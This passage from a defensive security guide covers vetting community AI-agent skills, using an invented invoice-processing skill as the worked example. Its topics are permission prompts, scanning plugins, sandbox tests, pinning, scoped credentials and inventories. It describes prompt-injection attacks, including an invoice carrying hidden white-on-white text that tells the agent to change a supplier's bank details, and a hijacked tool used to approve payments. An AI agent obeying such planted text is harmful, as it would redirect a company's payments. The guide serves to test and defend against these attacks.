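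Fewer prompts about more important actions should work better. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends requiring approval where a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse, and having the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide where approval is needed. NIST mentions "flight plans", which a user approves before the agent starts. SkillGuard lets users approve an action once or for the whole session, or refuse it. Its published results don't show how well this works, because the researchers approved every declared permission automatically.

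A permission prompt can't stop a harmful action inside a step the person has already approved. An agent can also ask the person for a password, and they may type it in.

### Reputation lookups during use

A file may arrive after the review, as the helper programs in the ClawHavoc campaign did. *VirusTotal Inside the Agent Loop* (April 2026), a post on VirusTotal's blog, introduces two experimental plugins that check files while an agent works. Both are community projects, not official VirusTotal products.

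The first, VT-sentinel, watches the folders that an OpenClaw agent uses and scans new files. It can quarantine known malware and block suspicious programs. The second, hermes-virustotal, calculates the hash of each file that the Hermes agent writes and adds VirusTotal's verdict to the model's context.

These plugins enforce less than a sandbox does. If VirusTotal is unreachable, hermes-virustotal lets the agent continue by default. Users can turn on blocking, but it covers only files identical to ones VirusTotal has already flagged. VT-sentinel normally checks instruction files such as SKILL.md by hash alone to protect private text, so it would miss a newly worded attack. Neither plugin is designed to detect an agent sending a harmless file to the wrong person.

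### Vetting a skill that handles invoices

Suppose a company receives 400 invoices a month as PDF files. An employee finds a community skill called invoice-totals, which reads each invoice and posts the supplier, date and total to the accounting system. This example is invented, but the Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar danger. In its scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool can change contracts and approve payments, and the records look normal because a trusted agent made the changes.

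OWASP's list is the closest thing to a standard for vetting skills, though it is still at version 0.5. NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on how agents should identify themselves and receive permissions. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

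Before vetting anything, the company should check whether its accounting system can already import invoices. If it can't, the company asks one question at each of eight steps, and some answers end the process.

| Step | Question | Finding that stops deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source and publisher | Who published these files, and are they the originals? | The skill falsely uses the accounting company's name, or comes from a recent copy of someone else's project |
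| Reading the files | Does every instruction and command serve the task? | An unexplained address, an order to hide something from the user, or a file nobody can read |
| Scanning | Did the reviewer miss anything? | Known malware, or a serious finding that the skill's purpose doesn't explain |
| Test run | What does the skill do with fake invoices? | A decoy reaches an unexpected address, or the agent obeys text hidden in an invoice |
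| Pinning | Will the company run the files it reviewed? | The skill has to fetch new code or instructions while it runs |
| Permissions | What is the worst the skill could do? | The accounting system offers only a key with full access |
| Owner and inventory | Who answers for the skill and can switch it off? | Nobody accepts the job |
| Fresh review | When does the approval end? | The company has no way to withdraw the skill's access |

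### From the publisher to the test run

The publisher is a freelance bookkeeper with a six-year-old GitHub account. The bookkeeper's business website links to the repository, which shows ten months of small changes. This gives the company a real person to contact, but it doesn't prove that the bookkeeper is honest or that nobody else has taken over the account.

The company can review the files using the eight-point check in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest* (Trent, 2026). The check includes reading the entire skill, comparing its scripts with its stated purpose, and looking for unexpected addresses and built-in passwords. The reviewer must not be the skill's author.

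The reviewer finds only one outside address in invoice-totals, and it belongs to the accounting system. One line of the script prints the system's full reply, including an access token. This is a common careless mistake, and the company deletes the line. Some doubt remains because attackers can hide instructions in characters that the agent reads but a person can't see.

A scanner can search for those characters. OWASP recommends combining fixed rules, a language model and a test run, and never relying only on a scanner that is itself a skill. By that rule, the company shouldn't use skill-vetter alone, even though it did best in the largest comparison. Suppose one scanner passes invoice-totals and another warns that the script reads a key and sends data out. A skill that posts totals has to do both, so the reviewer records the explanation and continues, though the first scanner's pass doesn't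 prove the skill is safe.

For the test run, the company sets up a sandbox with the model and agent software it plans to use. It adds 50 fake invoices with known totals, a practice account in the accounting system, and a decoy key for another service. One invoice contains an instruction to the agent, in white text on a white background, to change the supplier's bank details. Even a non-malicious skill brings strangers' text into the agent's context, so this invoice tests the agent as much as the skill.

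Suppose the agent ignores the hidden text, posts all 50 totals correctly and leaves the decoy key alone, and the log shows that it loaded the skill and ran the script. This is encouraging, but an agent with a 6% error rate would still have roughly a 5% chance of getting all 50 totals right (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). With that error rate, about 24 of the 400 invoices each month would be wrong. The agent might also obey a differently worded instruction, and the script could contain code that waits until a certain date to run.

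### Pinning, permissions and an owner

The company copies the corrected files into its own repository, reruns the scan and the test on them, and records their hash. It also pins the version of the package that reads PDFs. OWASP recommends that a person approve every update and that changed skills not reload automatically in daily use. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) proposes also checking, when the skill acts, that the code in use is still the code for which someone granted the permission. Some doubt remains because the pinned copy won't receive the bookkeeper's later fixes, and a new model may respond differently to the same instructions.

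In OWASP's proposed format, the skill's permissions could look like this:

```
permissions:
  files:
    read:
      - /invoices/incoming
    deny_write:
      - AGENTS.md
  network:
    allow:
      - api.accounts.example
    deny: "*"
  shell: true
```

The skill has to run its own script, so "shell" is set to true, and a script can do far more than read invoices. The company therefore enforces each limit separately. The container mounts the invoice folder as read-only, and a proxy allows connections only to the accounting system and the model's provider. The accounting credential lets the skill create draft entries but not finalize them, change bank details or approve payments.

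An accountant then checks each working day's drafts against the invoices, which means about 20 checks a month, each covering about 20 invoices. If the agent instead asked permission to open, process and post every invoice, someone would have to answer 1,200 prompts a month. The accountant still has to compare every total, so the skill saves more typing than checking.

A tired accountant could still miss false drafts, and invoice data could leave through an allowed address. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Invoices often contain bank details and confidential prices, so a company that follows this advice strictly would not deploy the skill.

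If the company goes ahead, it needs an inventory of every skill its agents may use. OWASP recommends recording each skill's name, version, hash and installation date, who installed it, and the result of the last scan. Trent adds a named owner, the tools and data the skill may use, and the date of the last review. He considers a shared table enough for a company with one team and fewer than ten skills.

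The head of accounts would be a good owner for invoice-totals, because that person will notice wrong totals. An engineer should be able to cancel the credential, since deleting the skill's folder doesn't cancel a key that someone has copied. OWASP describes how a skill without an owner can be forgotten and keep running with the access of a developer who has left the company.

An inventory can't show skills that employees have installed without telling anyone. Trent recommends software that searches machines for these skills and, where the agent supports it, settings that allow only approved skills to load.

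The last step is to set a date for the next review. Trent suggests removing unused skills every quarter, and three months is a reasonable interval for reviewing a skill that works with the accounts. An update, a new model, wider permissions, a newly installed skill or the owner's departure should bring the review forward. The company can also make the skill's access to the accounting system expire on the review date, so that the skill stops working if everyone forgets the review. The daily check of the drafts has to continue, because something could still go wrong the day after a review.

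Given these findings, the company could reasonably let invoice-totals create drafts if it accepts the risk to the invoice data, but it shouldn't let the skill post final entries.

### If the skill only needs to read

If the company instead asks the skill to read the invoices and write the totals to a file, the skill needs no accounting credential, and the proxy can block all connections except those to the model's provider.

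| | Reads invoices and posts drafts | Reads invoices only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the accounting system | Can create drafts | None |
| Addresses allowed | Accounting system and model's provider | Model's provider |
| Worst remaining harm | False entries and leaked invoices | Wrong totals and leaked invoices |
| Publisher the company can't identify | Good reason to choose another skill | Acceptable if the other checks go well |
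| Accounting system offers only a full-access key | Stops deployment | Doesn't matter |

The company can approve this version more easily, but it should still read the files, scan them and run the test with decoys, because the invoices are confidential. This version still needs a pinned copy, an owner and a review date.

Read access to the accounting system would require a credential and a network connection, and it might let the skill read salaries and customers' debts as well as invoices. A leak of that data would be harder to undo than a false draft.

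The company can also get most of the benefit of automatic posting without giving the skill any access to the accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separating the "Reader" role from the "Actuator" role, which carries out actions. Here, the skill would write the supplier, invoice number, date and total to a file, and a short conventional program would post them as drafts. The program would reject unknown suppliers, duplicate invoice numbers and totals above a set amount. It follows fixed rules, so hidden text in an invoice can't make it do anything else. It would still post a plausible but wrong total, so the accountant would have to keep checking.
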